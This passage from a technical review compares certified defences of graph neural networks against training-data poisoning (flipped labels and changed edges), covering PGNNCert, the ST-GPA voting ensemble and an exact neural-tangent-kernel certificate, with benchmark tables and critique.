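| DD | PGNNCert, edges grouped | 79% | 58% | 33% |
| DD | PGNNCert, nodes grouped | 77% | 34% | 1% |

PGNNCert is clearly better than bagging, but both datasets have only two classes, so a classifier that always predicts the more common label would score at least 50% under any attack. Compared with that baseline, the results for 10 edges are worthless and those for 5 edges are marginal at best.

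For node classification, Gosch and colleagues ran PGNNCert's published code with 60 groups and found that its certified accuracy against changed edges was again below that of a features-only network on every dataset. PGNNCert also doesn't cover false training labels.

### Too few labels and edges

Voting works well against poisoned image data because image datasets are large. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 1,000 groups still get 50 images each, and the resulting ensemble has a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 false labels. Gosch and colleagues showed that common graph datasets have too few labels for this. Cora-ML has 843 training labels in their setup, so splitting them into 80 groups leaves each group about 10 labels to cover 7 classes. The ensemble's accuracy was only about 40%, compared with 78.8% for a GCN trained on all the labels.

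Splitting the edges is no easier. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, so with 50 groups each voter gets about 160 edges. With more groups, the subgraphs have almost no connections. At about 30 groups, the ensemble had already become less accurate than a network using only node features.

Their remedy, ST-GPA, fills in the missing data separately within each group. For labels, it starts by running label propagation on the group's few labels. If row $i$ of $Y$ marks the known label of node $i$, the method repeats

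$$S \leftarrow \alpha\,\tilde A S + (1-\alpha)Y$$

until the scores $S$ settle, where $\tilde A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $\alpha$ is 0.9. It then gives the 50 highest-scoring nodes of each class a pseudo-label, which the group's network treats like a real one. A GNN trained on the enlarged set adds its own most confident predictions as further pseudo-labels, and the final network trains on everything. Propagation works best as the first step because it needs no training, and ten labels are too few to train a good network.

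Wrong pseudo-labels don't weaken the proof, because each group creates its pseudo-labels from its own labels and from edges and features that this attacker can't change. One false label may produce dozens of false pseudo-labels, but they all stay in one group and so change at most one vote.

To defend against changed edges, ST-GPA trains a GNN on each group's few real edges and then connects pairs of nodes that the GNN confidently assigns to the same class. A second GNN trains on the enlarged graph. Defending against false labels and changed edges together requires splitting both the labels and the edges and alternating between the two procedures.

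These additions raised the ensembles' accuracy to between 70% and 80% in most tests and greatly increased certified accuracy. On Cora-ML, certified accuracy with NodeFormer (a graph transformer) and 40 groups of labels rose from 20% to over 70%. Defending against both attacks at once was much harder on the smaller graphs, where labels and edges were so scarce that Gosch and colleagues could use only around 10 groups. Hardly any predictions on these graphs withstood even one change.

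ST-GPA's defence against false labels is more convincing than its defence against changed edges. With 800 groups, the usual number for changed edges, each voter on Cora-ML gets about 10 real edges. The method may add up to 20 times as many synthetic edges as the original graph has, or about 160,000. The real edges can hardly matter among so many synthetic ones, so most of the gain over the features-only network probably comes from the synthetic edges, which the method derives almost entirely from features and labels. A fairer baseline would run the same procedure with no real edges, and would be just as immune to changed edges. If it were as accurate as ST-GPA, the vote would be unnecessary.

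Both halves depend on neighbours usually sharing a class. On artificial graphs, the method began to help when at least 60% of edges connected nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, 81% of edges connect nodes of the same class.

On Cora-ML, the label defence takes about 6.4 seconds to train per group, or under nine minutes for 80 groups on one graphics card. The edge defence takes about 1.9 seconds per group, or 25 minutes for 800 groups, if it adds only as many synthetic edges as there are real ones. Adding more takes longer, which kept Gosch and colleagues from using the edge defence effectively on large graphs such as ogbn-arxiv, although the label defence did scale to that graph.

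It is unclear how far these ensembles' true robustness exceeds the certified radius. Gosch and colleagues tested an ensemble on edge changes optimised against a single GCN, and its accuracy barely changed. This is weak evidence of extra robustness, because the attack ignored how the hash divides the edges. Nobody has yet designed a strong attack for these ensembles.

### An exact certificate for flipped labels

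*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* certifies a single network rather than a majority vote. This is difficult because the attacker acts before training. Finding the worst set of false labels would require knowing which weights training would produce for each possible set, and no simple formula gives those weights.

For extremely wide networks it nearly does. As the layers grow wider, the effect of training depends only on a fixed table of similarities between nodes, called the neural tangent kernel. The similarity $Q_{ij}$ measures how much a small training step on node $j$ would move the network's output for node $i$. With a suitable loss function, an infinitely wide network gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, that uses these similarities. With two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and $m$ labelled nodes,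 its score for a target $t$ is

$$p_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}.$$

The sign of $p_t$ gives the class. Training only has to choose the weights $\alpha_i$, each between 0 and a constant $C$. This problem is convex, so a short list of conditions identifies the best weights without running any training. Let $m_i = y_i \sum_j y_j \alpha_j Q_{ij}$ be the margin of labelled node $i$. The weights are optimal exactly when every labelled node meets one of these conditions:

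- $\alpha_i = 0$ and $m_i \ge 1$
- $0 < \alpha_i < C$ and $m_i = 1$
- $\alpha_i = C$ and $m_i \le 1$

The certifier adds these conditions as constraints and lets the attacker choose the labels $y_i$, up to the allowed number of flips. Products such as $y_i\alpha_i$ are not linear, but because each label has only two possible values, they can be rewritten as linear constraints in the same way that exact verifiers handle uncertain edges. The result is a mixed-integer program that minimises the score of the original class. If the minimum is positive, no allowed set of false labels changes the prediction. None of these steps relaxes the problem, so the certificate is exact for infinitely wide networks.

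Real networks have a finite width $w$, and their outputs differ from the support vector machine's by at most a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. The randomness comes from the network's starting weights, not from sampling votes. For a fixed width, the certificate is no longer exact and holds only with high probability. It guarantees little for a network with eight hidden units, like the GCNs in ST-GPA.

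An exact certificate allows architectures to be compared without differences in how loose a bound is for each. On the Karate Club network, a small social network, a single false label can reduce a GCN's accuracy by 50%. Removing the ReLU made the network significantly more robust there, but the ranking of architectures changed from one dataset to another. Most architectures showed a plateau, a range of medium budgets over which additional false labels did little harm.

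However, the program scales poorly because it needs a variable for every pair of labelled nodes. Gosch and colleagues put its limit at 100 to 200 training labels, but the smallest dataset in their own tests has 633. They therefore compared the two methods on a two-class version of Cora-ML with few labels. The table gives certified accuracy, with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Labels flipped | ST-GPA | Exact kernel certificate |
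|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5% ± 17.8 | 68.7% ± 6.8 |
| 10% | 36.2% ± 1.4 | 32.6% ± 2.0 |

ST-GPA can outperform an exact method at 10% because the two certify different models. The kernel certificate finds the true worst case of one very wide network, while ST-GPA gives a possibly loose bound for an ensemble that may be more robust. At 5%, the spread between ST-GPA's runs is far larger than the difference between the methods. Having so few labels is also the least favorable setting for ST-GPA.
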